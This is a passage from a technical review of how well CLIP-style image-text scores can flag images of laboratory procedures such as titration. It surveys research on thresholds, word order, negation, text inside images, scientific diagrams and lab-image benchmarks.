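Separate thresholds avoid the problem if the developer sets each one the same number of standard deviations above its prompt's average score on a random sample of images. That number must rise as the developer adds prompts, to keep the total number of false alarms from growing. If scores are normally distributed, a cut-off of 3 standard deviations flags 1 in 740 ordinary images for each prompt. Fifty prompts could then flag up to 6.8% of ordinary images, if no two prompts flagged the same ones. To bring the total back to 1 in 740, each prompt may flag only 1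 in 37,000, which takes a cut-off of about 4 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.02, every threshold rises by 0.02, and the filter would miss a titration image that scored 0.01 above the old threshold. The benefit of specific prompts in ImageNet suggests that adding them is usually worthwhile despite such misses, but a developer should drop prompts that add false alarms without finding new targets.

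### Word order and relations

A prompt for a laboratory procedure needs to convey what someone is doing with the equipment as well as which objects are present. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether models register more than a list of objects. Their Attribution, Relation and Order benchmark (ARO) has more than 50,000 cases. In most of them, a model chooses between two captions with the same words, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In others, it chooses from the original caption and four scrambled versions.

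CLIP chose correctly in 63% of the relation cases and 62% of the cases that paired objects with properties. Guessing would give 50%. Averaged over the types of relation, it scored 56% on positions and 61% on verbs.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues think that CLIP's training does little to make it learn word order. When they scrambled the captions in two standard image-search tests, most models still found the right pictures nearly as often. The words alone are usually enough to pick out a picture, because few other pictures in the test collection or in a training batch fit the same words in a different order.

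NegCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned to handle relations between objects better. It was trained on COCO, with word-swapped captions as wrong answers and similar pictures in the same batch, and reached 81% on a test of relations. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that such tests exaggerate the improvement. Many of the wrong captions were absurd or ungrammatical, so programs that judged only the text beat the best CLIP models on nine of ten existing tasks. Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write plausible wrong captions, checked them by hand and balanced the set so that judging the text alone no longer helped.

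In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) ran CLIP, NegCLIP and their own fix on both benchmarks. The fix adds one linear layer after the text encoder.

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP | CLIP with linear layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARO, relations | 50% | 63% | 81% | 82% |
| ARO, word order in COCO captions | 20% | 48% | 86% | 81% |
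| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 50% | 62% | 75% | 74% |
| SugarCrepe, replaced words | 50% | 80% | 85% | 82% |

NegCLIP gains 38 points on ARO's word-order test but only 13 on SugarCrepe's swapped-word test. The gain is much smaller when the wrong caption makes sense, as it would for a laboratory image. For example, "a student pouring from the flask into the beaker" and "a student pouring from the beaker into the flask" are equally plausible.

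The linear layer works because, as with flower species, CLIP's embeddings contain more information than the prompt score uses. Koishigarina and colleagues made pictures of coloured shapes and trained simple classifiers on the image embeddings to name the colour of a given shape. The classifiers were 96% accurate, even on combinations missing from their training data. Yet CLIP chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped only 58% of the time. The text embeddings also encoded which colour went with which shape, but they did so differently from the image embeddings, so the dot product did not reflect the match. The linear layer raised accuracy on the caption choice to 95%.

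Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, offer a proof that seems to rule this out. They argue that no space like CLIP's can represent both what a picture contains and which properties belong to which objects, and that transforming the embeddings afterwards cannot help. The proof treats the embedding of a picture with two objects as the sum of its parts, so a red cube with a blue sphere has the same embedding as a blue cube with a red sphere. The classifiers' 96% accuracy shows that real CLIP embeddings are not exact sums, but they may be close enough to explain why the plain score is so insensitive.

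Kang and colleagues instead propose a method that compares every part of the picture with every word. On a test of spatial relations where guessing gives 25%, it raised accuracy from 31% to 64%. A filter using this method would have to store about 200 vectors per image instead of one, so, like cropping, it is practical only for a small preselected set.

The score for a prompt such as "a student squeezing a pipette over a flask" will therefore depend mostly on whether the image shows a student, a pipette and a flask. An image may score almost as high when the pipette lies unused on the bench. The linear layer is an easy remedy to try because it changes only the text side and works with image embeddings that a developer has already stored, although it slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary single-object classification.

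### Negation

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a set of 79,000 examples. In its multiple-choice part, a model picks the true caption from four, some of which say that something is absent. CLIP ViT-B/32 was right 39% of the time on COCO images, and most of the other models were close to the 25% expected from guessing. Larger CLIP models and SigLIP did no better.

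On another image set, VOC2007, CLIP scored 82% when the true caption said what was present and 3% when it said what was absent. The second figure is far below chance because CLIP largely ignores "not" and picks false captions that mention what is in the picture. If a picture shows a dog and no cat, the true caption might be "this image does not include a cat" and a false one "this image does not include a dog", and CLIP picks the false one.

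Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on millions of captions with negation, which raised accuracy on COCO from 39.2% to 54.4%. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) reports over 99% on CC-Neg, a different test built from fixed sentence patterns, and notes that each earlier method worked well on only one type of negation. Fine-tuning can also damage other abilities. *Not Just What's There* (2026) found a marked drop on ImageNet for one model fine-tuned for negation. Its own method avoids this by leaving CLIP's weights unchanged.

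Some of the gains may come from NegBench counting only one picture as correct for each image search, even if others fit. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, had a multimodal language model judge the pictures instead. CLIP's top result was fully correct for 40% of the queries, compared with 44% for the model fine-tuned on Alhamoud and colleagues' data and 53% for NegCLIP. Most of CLIP's failures had little to do with negation, since the picture matched the rest of the description in only 47% of cases.

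Sammani and colleagues also found that CLIP's text encoder does encode negation. A simple classifier on its intermediate layers distinguished captions from their negated versions with at least 99% accuracy. Shifting the text embedding in the direction this classifier learned raised the share of correct top results on short queries from 45% to 54%.

### "A laboratory, but not a teaching demonstration"

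A developer who wants to flag images of laboratories but not of school lessons might write the prompt "a laboratory, but not a teaching demonstration". If CLIP ignores "but not", the prompt's embedding lies roughly midway between the embeddings of "a laboratory" and "a teaching demonstration". Showing a teaching demonstration then raises an image's score instead of lowering it.

Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025), in *SpaceVLM*, get round this by splitting such a sentence into two affirmative prompts. With $e_a$ for the embedding of the wanted part, $e_n$ for that of the unwanted part and $\theta$ for the angle between them, they score images against

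$$d=\frac{\sin(\alpha+\theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\,e_a-\frac{\sin(\alpha-\theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\,e_n$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle within which a vector counts as close to either part. (The paper prints a plus sign between the two terms, but its pseudocode and the geometry require a minus.) The best values of $\cos\alpha$ were between 0.90 and 0.95.

The next table gives invented scores for two photographs, assuming a cosine similarity of 0.8 between the two text embeddings and $\cos\alpha = 0.9$. With these values, $d$ is about $1.16\,e_a-0.21\,e_n$.

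| Photograph | "a laboratory" | "a teaching demonstration" | Whole sentence, ignoring "but not" | Score against $d$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research laboratory | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Demonstration in a school laboratory | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

With the whole sentence as the prompt and a threshold of 0.24, the filter flags the school and misses the research laboratory, the reverse of what the developer wanted. With the combined vector $d$, it classifies both correctly.

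On NegBench's COCO questions, the method raised accuracy from 39.2% to 66.3% for CLIP and from 29.8% to 63.6% for SigLIP 2, without changing either model. On negated captions for video clips, accuracy with CLIP rose only from 16% to 34%. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ for each dataset. They also used small parts of COCO and VOC2007 to train the language model that splits the sentences, but a developer who writes the two prompts by hand doesn't need that model.

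A filter doesn't strictly need the formula either. It can flag images that score above one threshold for "a laboratory" and below another for "a teaching demonstration". Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues offer a proof that no single vector can separate pictures without cats from pictures with cats, but the proof doesn't exclude negative scores. Reversing the embedding of "a cat" reverses the ranking, so it puts pictures without cats first exactly as well as the ordinary embedding puts pictures with cats first. A filter can therefore exclude something about as well as CLIP can recognise it. Cats are easy to recognise, but a teaching demonstration may look like any other laboratory work if the picture shows only hands and glassware.

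A developer could send doubtful images to a multimodal language model, but these models can also mishandle negation. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *NegVQA*, tested 20 such models on 7,379 two-choice questions and found that accuracy dropped substantially when they negated the questions. Sammani and colleagues avoided the problem by asking whether the unwanted object was in the picture and counting "no" as the right answer. A laboratory filter could likewise ask "Does this picture show a school lesson?" and keep the flag only if the answer is no.

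## Diagrams, scanned pages and writing inside pictures

Most of the tests so far used photographs, but people also teach laboratory work with drawings of apparatus, flowcharts and printed instructions. A training set may include a titration as a line drawing from a textbook or as a scanned worksheet with no picture. CLIP is worse at recognising the contents of drawings than of photographs. It can also recognise short pieces of text, so a matching word in an image can raise the prompt score whatever else the image shows.

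### Sorting archive pages

The Institute of Archaeology in Prague has about 650,000 scanned pages from the past hundred years, most of them without useful descriptions. Lutsai (2025), in *Page image classification for content-specific data processing*, tested ways to sort them automatically, so that typed reports could go to text-recognition software and drawings to other tools. The thesis uses eleven classes:

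- drawings and photographs, each either alone or in a table-like layout (four classes)
- tables and forms, either handwritten, typewritten or printed (three classes)
- plain text, either handwritten, typewritten, printed or mixed (four classes)

Lutsai tried four of OpenAI's CLIP models with nine sets of class descriptions, which ranged from a few words per class to detailed notes on layout. Two of the sets came from AI research tools instructed to follow good practice for CLIP prompts. Without training on the pages, the models averaged 35.7% accuracy. The best combination reached 50.1% with a detailed set of descriptions and ViT-B/32, which needs the least computing of the four. The model that needs the most computing, a version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images, reached 41.7% at best, with short descriptions. Accuracy did not consistently improve with larger models or longer descriptions.

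Mixed text made up 29% of the labelled pages, so a program that gave every page that label would have scored about 29% on a similar test set, only about seven percentage points below 35.7%. A random forest, a much older type of classifier, reached 75.3% after training on labelled pages.

However, the task was harder in one respect than a laboratory filter's would be, because seven of the eleven classes contain only text or tables and differ in script and layout. A laboratory filter could ignore those differences. Lutsai notes that CLIP can separate broad visual concepts, and a developer who only wanted to separate drawings from text would probably get better results.

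Fine-tuning on 38,625 labelled pages raised the accuracy of the best CLIP model to 99.1% on 5,449 test pages. An ordinary image classifier did equally well (99.2%), so CLIP's language training gave no advantage once there were enough labels. Accuracy on a new collection would probably be somewhat lower for both, because pages from the same document could appear in both the training and the test set. Lutsai also left out some pages from the 1990s that were hard to label. On a larger test set with more varied pages, the CLIP models' average accuracy fell by 3 to 4%.

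### Sorting figures from research papers

Prompts worked much better for Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026). In *DiagramBank*, they collected diagrams from machine-learning papers as examples for AI systems that draw new ones. They used OpenCLIP to sort figures into diagrams, plots, photographs and everything else. Each class had four to six prompts, such as "a block diagram with arrows", whose embeddings they averaged into one vector.

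Two multimodal language models then checked every figure that OpenCLIP had classified as a diagram or had put in another class with confidence below 0.70. A third, stronger model settled the disagreements.

| OpenCLIP's decision | Figures checked | Kept as diagrams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagram | 60,717 | 52,034 (86%) |
| Another class, with low confidence | 33,459 | 5,066 (15%) |

A person then looked at 500 of the kept figures without knowing how the models had classified them. The results imply that only about 93% of the 52,034 were diagrams, which puts OpenCLIP's precision at about 80%. Its recall was at most 91%, since nobody checked the figures it had confidently put in other classes.

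This result is far better than the archive's, probably because there were only four classes, the figures were clean digital images and the prompts described what machine-learning papers usually contain. Precision would be lower on web data, where diagrams are rarer, but the prompts worked well as a fast first step before the slower models.

### What the figure is about

A laboratory filter has to find diagrams and also distinguish a diagram of a titration from one of a water heater. *SciMMIR* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can match scientific figures and tables to their captions. For each caption, a model had to find the right image among 16,263.

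CLIP was good at recognising the type of image. For captions that described a table of results, 89% of the ten best matches were pictures of tables, compared with 29% of the whole collection. But the correct image was among the ten best matches for only 0.72% of all captions, which is about twelve times better than chance and still too low to be much use.

Fine-tuning CLIP on almost 500,000 figures and tables raised this share to 13.5%. Wu and colleagues then ran optical character recognition (OCR), which turns writing in an image into text, and combined the text and image embeddings. The share rose to 29.6%.

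| Type of image | Fine-tuned CLIP | Fine-tuned CLIP with OCR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagrams of systems and designs | 16.9% | 22.7% |
| Illustrations of concepts | 15.3% | 23.2% |
| Figures showing results | 15.4% | 31.0% |
| Tables | 8.8% | 29.5% |

OCR helped least with diagrams and illustrations, the types most like a drawing of laboratory apparatus.

Newer models have not solved the problem. Kumar, Leutner and Kläui (2026), in *Accelerating experimental spintronics research through context provisioning for LLM agents*, searched 63,825 physics figures for the answers to 100 questions. With image embeddings from SigLIP, SigLIP 2 or OpenCLIP, the right figure was among the top ten results for 4% to 5% of the questions. When they used a text model to compare the questions with the figures' captions instead, the right figure was in the top ten for 92%. The language model that wrote the questions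 may have worked from the captions, which would have favoured this method. But Kumar and colleagues point out that many scientific figures can't be understood without the experimental conditions given in their captions.

These tests are harder than filtering because the model must find one particular figure among thousands of similar ones, whereas a filter can flag every drawing of a burette without telling them apart. A recall of 0.72% or 5% therefore can't be used to estimate how many titration drawings a filter would find. The results do suggest that a developer should check captions as well as images when the captions are good, as they usually are for journal figures.

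Results on school science questions are similar. In *Measuring Vision-Language STEM Skills of Neural Models*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) collected about a million multiple-choice questions with images, mostly for children up to eighth grade (about age 14). They tested nine CLIP models without further training and fine-tuned one of them.

| Subject | Guessing | CLIP, without training | CLIP, fine-tuned |
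| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science | 38.6% | 47.8% to 50.9% | 87.0% |
| Technology | 25.0% | 63.7% to 70.0% | 71.9% |
| Engineering | 44.9% | 46.7% to 59.5% | 67.7% |
| Mathematics | 39.1% | 42.8% to 44.3% | 78.4% |

In science, CLIP did no better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, a language model that was given only the questions and automatic descriptions of the images. CLIP did best in technology, where questions include naming the parts of a computer. It can recognise an object in a picture, but a typical science question asks which of two pairs of magnets attracts more strongly, and the answer depends on distances and labels. The jump to 87.0% after fine-tuning calls for some caution, because the science questions cover only 82 skills, with over 2,000 questions for each, so many test questions probably closely resembled the training questions.

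Much of a flowchart's meaning is in its arrows. Reversing the arrow between "fill the burette" and "read the scale" changes the procedure but leaves the boxes and words the same. Sasaki (2025), in *Structure-aware Contrastive Learning for Diagram Understanding of Multimodal Models*, argues that CLIP neglects arrows because it was trained mostly on natural scenes and focuses on nouns. CLIP has the same weakness with word order.

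To correct this, Sasaki cut flowcharts into pieces with three neighbouring boxes and generated captions such as "An arrow points from node A to node B". The training set also included copies with swapped labels or with reversed or missing arrows. Training pushed the embeddings of these copies away from that of the original, and pulled the original towards a version that ran from bottom to top, which looks different but means the same. The resulting model matched flowcharts to text substantially better than standard CLIP did. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) reports that the original CLIP performed poorly on charts and tries a similar remedy, using nearly correct captions as negative examples.

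A laboratory filter may not need to detect which way the arrows in a flowchart point. If it only has to recognise that the flowchart is about titration, the words in the boxes matter more.

### How CLIP reads words in pictures

CLIP learned to read text in images because its training rewards any clue that connects an image to its caption. If a book cover and its caption both say "Organic Chemistry", CLIP can match them without recognising anything else on the cover.

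Many images in web datasets contain words from their own captions. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on the images in LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. Of 1.99 billion images, 1.08 billion (55%) contained writing, and 664 million (33%) contained at least one word from their caption.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand and got a slightly higher figure.

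| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- |
| The picture; there is no writing | 46.7% |
| The picture; the writing is unrelated | 9.8% |
| Both the picture and the writing | 19.1% |
| Only the writing | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

The writing in the image matched the caption in about 40% of the pairs, and in half of those, nothing else in the image did. The difference from 33% is unsurprising, since software misreads words that a person can read.

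LAION's own filter probably contributes to these high numbers. Lin and colleagues measured how much writing adds to the similarity between an image and its caption, using the same small CLIP model LAION had used. They painted over the writing in each image and recomputed the score. As a control, they painted over the areas where other images had writing, to see how much of the drop in score came from damage to the picture.

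| Images | Average similarity to caption |
| --- | --- |
| Without writing | 0.322 |
| With writing | 0.336 |
| With writing, after painting over other areas | 0.326 |
| With writing, after painting over all the writing | 0.297 |

Removing the writing lowered the average score by 0.039, and the damage accounts for only about 0.010 of that. With LAION's threshold at 0.28, the remaining 0.03 is large enough that many pairs must have passed only because CLIP could read a word in the image. A textbook drawing with a label that repeats its caption was therefore more likely to get into LAION-5B than the same drawing without the label.

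The effect is strongest when the image contains only text. Lin and colleagues printed single words on blank backgrounds and compared each image with its word. The average similarity for CLIP was 0.317, almost as high as the average between LAION images without writing and their full captions. For an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B, it was 0.368. Both models gave higher scores to longer words and slightly higher scores to rarer ones. Laboratory terms such as "chromatography" are long and rare, so CLIP may give them particularly high scores, even if its training data included few photographs of the procedure.

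The smaller CLIP models shrink an image to 224 pixels across, so a printed line of 80 characters has fewer than three pixels per character. A heading on a scanned page may still be legible, but the instructions below it won't be.

### A labelled drawing and an unlabelled one

Suppose a textbook has a line drawing of a burette clamped above a flask, with the word "titration" printed underneath. A worksheet uses the same drawing without the word. A third image shows the plain cover of an exercise book called "Titration". The next table gives invented scores for these images with the prompt "a titration", before and after the developer paints over any writing.

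| Image | Prompt score | Prompt score with writing covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled drawing | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Unlabelled drawing | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Book cover | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Drawing of a kitchen tap | 0.19 | 0.19 |

With a threshold of 0.26, the filter catches the labelled drawing, misses the unlabelled one and flags the book cover, which doesn't explain how to titrate. Lowering the threshold to 0.22 would catch both drawings but still flag the cover, along with exam timetables, shop listings and conference posters that mention titration. If the developer masks the writing first, a threshold of 0.22 separates the two drawings from the other images.

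Maini and colleagues used this technique to clean training data. They located the writing with a program that doesn't read it, which takes about a tenth of the computing that reading would. They filled each area of writing with the average colour of its surroundings, computed the similarity between the covered image and its caption, and discarded the half of the pairs with the lowest scores. They then trained models on the original images from the remaining pairs. With a pool of 64 million LAION pairs, a small CLIP model trained on the remaining half reached 25.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 20.4% for one trained on the whole pool. Keeping the half with the highest CLIP scores when the writing was left visible gave 20.1%.

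For a laboratory filter, covering the writing has the same drawback as cropping. Each altered image must be embedded again because its stored embedding no longer applies, so the method is practical only for a preselected set of images.

Another option is a CLIP model that responds less to writing in images. Lin and colleagues trained one on 107 million LAION images without detectable writing. Its average similarity for words on blank backgrounds was 0.163, about half of CLIP's, but its ImageNet accuracy was also lower, at 52.6% compared with 63.3%. Some of that gap is probably because CLIP was trained on about four times as many images. In smaller experiments with equal amounts of data, leaving out images with writing improved accuracy.

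Ignoring all writing would be a mistake if the filter is also meant to catch printed instructions. A scanned page headed "Titration: method" may describe every step without a drawing, and covering the writing leaves the page almost blank. CLIP could at best read the heading, which looks the same on a page of instructions and on a page of exam results. To tell the two pages apart, a developer would have to run OCR and pass the text to a text filter. Prompts such as "a scanned page of printed text" could help select the images that need OCR, although the results from the Prague archive suggest that a classifier trained on labelled pages would select them much more reliably.

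Labels on drawings often name the parts instead of the procedure. The labels "burette", "clamp" and "conical flask" would presumably raise a drawing's score more for a prompt that contains those words than for "a titration". Unrelated writing can also lower a score. Lin and colleagues found that some images matched their captions better after they removed the writing.

### Models trained on journal figures

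If CLIP knows too little about scientific images, one solution is to train it on them. Microsoft Research trained BiomedCLIP on 15 million figure-caption pairs from 4.4 million articles (*BiomedCLIP*, 2023). For *BIOMEDICA* (2025), Lozano, Sun and colleagues collected 24 million pairs from over 6 million articles and used them to train an existing OpenCLIP model further, producing BMC-CLIP.

Plots and charts made up 57% of the images in the collection. The best version of BMC-CLIP was trained on only 6 million image-caption pairs, which excluded plots, tables and equations but included illustrative diagrams, chemical structures, and tools and materials. The next table compares it with BiomedCLIP and the original OpenCLIP on some of the 35 classification tasks. All three models classified the images using text prompts, without training on the tasks.

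| Type of image | Tasks | OpenCLIP | BiomedCLIP | BMC-CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin conditions | 1 | 20.4% | 36.0% | 65.8% |
| Retina | 1 | 23.8% | 26.1% | 43.6% |
| Tumour tissue under the microscope | 4 | 43.9% | 48.8% | 55.8% |
| Structures in cells | 3 | 44.8% | 49.1% | 53.5% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 60.9% | 56.0% | 56.7% |
| Keyhole surgery | 10 | 67.5% | 53.4% | 55.3% |

Lozano and colleagues report an average of 47.7% for BMC-CLIP and 41.2% for both OpenCLIP and BiomedCLIP. They averaged over ten types of image, so the single task on skin conditions counts as much as the ten surgery tasks combined. If every task counts equally, BMC-CLIP scores 45.2%, OpenCLIP 45.0% and BiomedCLIP 42.5%. Training on journal figures clearly helped with some medical and microscope images, but it did not make the model better in general.

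The surgery results are the most relevant to laboratory procedures, because the images show work in progress. OpenCLIP scored 12 points higher on them than BMC-CLIP, which is the same model with further training on journal figures. That training evidently made it lose some of what it had learned from the web. Averaging the two models' weights recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy on surgery to 62.2%, but reduced accuracy on skin conditions to 28.5%.

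None of the tasks involved diagrams, flowcharts or drawings of apparatus. BMC-CLIP's training set included many scientific illustrations, so it might recognise a drawing of a titration better than OpenCLIP, but the published results don't cover this. Seven experts categorised the training images by labelling 2,000 clusters of similar pictures, and *A Large-Scale Vision-Language Dataset Derived from Open Scientific Literature* (2025) mentions ready-made subsets, including one of medical diagrams. A developer could take a few hundred drawings from such a subset, add some of burettes and flasks, and compare the two models with the labels in the drawings visible and then covered.

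## Laboratory photographs and videos

No published study appears to have tested CLIP prompt scores on photographs or videos of people doing laboratory work. Estimates of how well a laboratory prompt would perform have to come from related tests, most of which used trained detectors or multimodal language models.

*MicroCLIP* (2026) reports the nearest direct test, in which models classified 160 microscope images by which of five structures inside a cell each one showed. CLIP's ViT-B/16 model was right 12.5% of the time and DFN2B-CLIP, a later model of the same design, 17.5%, while random guessing would give 20%. But these images show the results of experiments rather than people carrying them out. They also look very different from the photographs that CLIP mostly learned from, as do the scanned archive pages on which Lutsai found an average accuracy of 36%. The result is therefore a poor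 guide to how CLIP would score a photograph of a student with a burette.

The other tests cover the recognition of equipment and of procedures.

### Glassware

LabPics is a series of image datasets of laboratory vessels and their contents. The first release, from 2020, has 2,187 images with labels for the vessels and their contents, such as liquid, powder or foam. In *Computer vision for liquid samples in hospitals and medical labs*, Eppel, Xu and Aspuru-Guzik (2021) added 1,300 images from hospitals and medical laboratories and a preliminary set of 6,500 from chemistry experiments. They trained one network to outline the vessels, another to outline the contents and a third to identify how the vessels were connected.

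The networks often found the right region but mislabeled it. The table shows the results for vessel contents. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many regions the network found with how closely it outlined them.

| Contents | Outline only | Outline and correct label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liquid | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Blood | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Powder | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Urine | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Gel | 0.89 | 0.00 |

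Results were good for common labels such as "liquid" and poor for rare ones such as "gel". The network outlined vessels well but usually put them in the wrong class. The poor results on rare labels match those for CLIP on rare concepts, although these networks learned from a few thousand labelled images rather than from web captions.

The network for connections did better, finding 83% to 85% of the cases in which one vessel was inside another or linked to it, and 88% to 95% of its positive predictions were correct. A trained detector has a clear advantage here because CLIP does little better than chance on many questions about how objects relate to each other.

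Transparent glass is hard to recognise because it bends the light from whatever is behind it, reflects lamps and windows, and has no stable texture of its own (Ding, Qian and colleagues, 2026, *From Transparent Labware Segmentation to Collision Avoidance*). The inside of an empty beaker mostly looks like a distorted piece of the background, so the outline is a more reliable clue.

Ding and colleagues found LabPics too coarse for training robots to avoid glassware, since very different shapes share one label. They built LabGlass-IS, a dataset of 3,485 images with 6,099 labelled objects in 21 categories. The images are frames from videos of real laboratory benches, filmed from several angles and distances. They also added an edge-detection component to a standard image-segmentation network. The modified network's outlines scored 97.8 out of 100 for accuracy to within two pixels, compared with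 78.9 for FastSAM, a general-purpose model that received each object's position from another detector.

The frames in LabGlass-IS are 640 by 480 pixels. CLIP's usual preprocessing shrinks them to a height of 224 pixels, so a burette 10 pixels wide would become less than 5 pixels wide. CLIP's score for "a burette" would probably depend more on the stand, the clamp and any coloured liquid than on the glass.

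The liquid inside can also be difficult to see. For *Phase-Interface Instance Segmentation as a Visual Sensor for Laboratory Process Monitoring* (2026), Li, Yang and colleagues labelled the boundaries between liquids, solids and air in 3,668 images, some of them from online laboratory videos. These boundaries are often faint, thin and distorted by the glass. About 11% of the labelled objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, and the most crowded image contained 112 objects. Their trained network still reached an average precision of 84.4%, counting an outline as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half, so the images do contain enough visual information for a trained network to detect these boundaries.

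These datasets would be useful to someone building a laboratory filter. *Real-world chemistry lab image dataset for equipment recognition across 25 apparatus categories* (Hossain, Haque and colleagues, 2025) adds 4,599 photographs, taken in varied lighting and with overlapping objects. Pictures of glassware not in use are ordinary technical images, so a developer could use them to measure how often a procedure filter raises a false alarm.

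### Steps and hand movements

To recognise a procedure, a model has to recognise what someone is doing with the equipment. Yagi, Ohashi and colleagues (2024), in *FineBio*, filmed 32 people performing mock molecular-biology experiments, such as extracting DNA from cells. The 226 recordings last 14.5 hours in total. Yagi and colleagues labelled them at several levels of detail:

- The protocol is the whole experiment. There are seven, and a run lasts 3.9 minutes on average.
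- A step is one instruction in the protocol, such as adding a washing solution. There are 32 kinds, with an average length of 14 seconds.
- An atomic operation is a single hand movement, which takes about 0.9 seconds. Its label gives the verb, the object in the hand and any object that this one acts on.
- Boxes mark the hands and 33 kinds of tool in 1,935 selected frames.

Drawing liquid into a pipette takes five atomic operations: picking up the pipette, pressing its button, putting the tip into the tube, releasing the button and taking the tip out.

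Yagi and colleagues trained existing models on head-mounted camera video from 22 of the participants and tested them on video from other people.

| Task | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Naming the current step | 90.2% of frames correct |
| Finding hand movements, verb only | mAP 60.0 |
| Finding hand movements, verb and both objects | mAP 34.1 |
| Finding large objects | average precision 62.5 |
| Finding small objects | average precision 12.6 |

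The 90.2% comes from nearly ideal conditions. Everyone used the same tools and followed the steps in a fixed order, and Yagi and colleagues left out the runs with serious mistakes. The model could therefore work out the current step partly from the earlier ones. It still confused adding a wash buffer with adding ethanol, because in both steps a hand moves liquid from one tube to another.

A web photograph gives a filter only one moment of a procedure. To draw up liquid, a person presses the pipette's button before putting the tip in the liquid, then presses it again later to push the liquid out. A photograph of a thumb on the button and a tip in a tube can show either step.

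Linking hands to objects was harder still. The detectors located hands with an average precision of about 95, but when they also had to identify what the hand was using, this dropped to 22 for the right hand and 6.5 for the left. The left hand often held the small tubes, and the objects on the table were close together, some inside others.

Models did much worse on recordings of students. *PhysLab* (Zou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 620 videos, 31 hours in all, of university students doing four physics experiments, such as measuring the surface tension of a liquid. The students worked without help, varied the order of the steps and made mistakes. The best of four methods named the right step in 38.7% of frames, and in 41.5% when it received the list of steps in advance. Zou and colleagues attributed the low accuracy partly to hidden objects and to different operations that look alike.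 Three of the methods were designed to learn from lists of steps instead of frame-by-frame labels, which may also explain some of the gap between PhysLab and FineBio.

Results on single frames were more encouraging. In another test on PhysLab, trained detectors had to mark the student and the instrument in a still frame and name the interaction between them. The best reached an mAP of 71.4, compared with 44.3 on HICO-DET, a dataset of everyday interactions. PhysLab is easier in that it has only 34 kinds of object and 24 verbs. A trained detector might work well for a short list of procedures in familiar laboratories, but web images come from many more places.

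### BEAKER

The most detailed test on laboratory images is *BEAKER* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 questions about real photographs and videos of chemical laboratories. The researchers put the questions to 28 multimodal language models to find out whether such models could guide laboratory robots.

Chemists went through 11,128 images and kept 883 that resembled real working conditions. Ten pairs, each with a chemist and a specialist in AI for robots, then wrote 1,500 questions without AI. Other pairs tried to answer them without seeing the correct answers. A third of the questions were dropped in review, including those that anyone could answer from an obvious visual clue. Three chemists who had not helped build the benchmark answered all remaining questions to provide a human baseline.

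| Task | Average of 28 models | Best model | Chemists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying equipment and reagents in images | 40.0 | 66.7 | 96.7 |
| Recognising states in images, such as whether a solid has formed | 43.9 | 61.7 | 93.3 |
| Recognising operations in images | 57.3 | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Recognising operations in 4-second videos | 65.7 | 82.4 | 94.4 |
| Putting the steps of a video in order | 54.3 | 85.9 | 95.0 |
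| Marking the exact part to handle in an image | 9.7 | 34.5 | 88.0 |

Random choice would score about 30 on the multiple-choice questions about images, so the average model was only 10 points above chance at identifying equipment and reagents. Models trained specifically on chemistry did no better than general ones. Across all tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 59.2, while the chemists scored 93.3. Newer models may score higher.

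The ranking of individual models on an image task means little. Each of the first three tasks in the table has only 60 questions, so one answer changes a score by 1.7 points, and the best of 28 scores will be partly due to luck. The gap between models and chemists is far too large to be due to luck.

Models were better at following the general course of an experiment than at recognising details. They had the most trouble ordering steps in videos of about 50 seconds, where they averaged 37.1, compared with 68.8 for 4-second clips and 57.0 for recordings of about nine minutes. Lin and colleagues think the boundaries between steps are harder to see in the mid-length videos. When they gave three of the models captions written by experts, scores on those videos roughly doubled, so the models could evidently order the steps once someone had described them.

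*Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (2025), an earlier benchmark, reported that models recognised laboratory equipment with an average accuracy of 77%, nearly twice the figure in BEAKER. The models tested in BEAKER are mostly newer, so the difference probably comes from the questions. BEAKER also asks about reagents, two-thirds of its image questions use cluttered or complicated scenes, and its reviewers removed easy items. A model that can distinguish a funnel from a flask may still confuse two kinds of funnel.

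### What this implies for prompt scores

BEAKER did not test CLIP, but CLIP would probably also have trouble with fine details. A multimodal language model typically receives many vectors for one picture, each describing a small part of it, and can combine them according to the question. CLIP has only one embedding for the whole picture. If multimodal language models often misidentify a piece of apparatus, CLIP is unlikely to identify it reliably with a single dot product.

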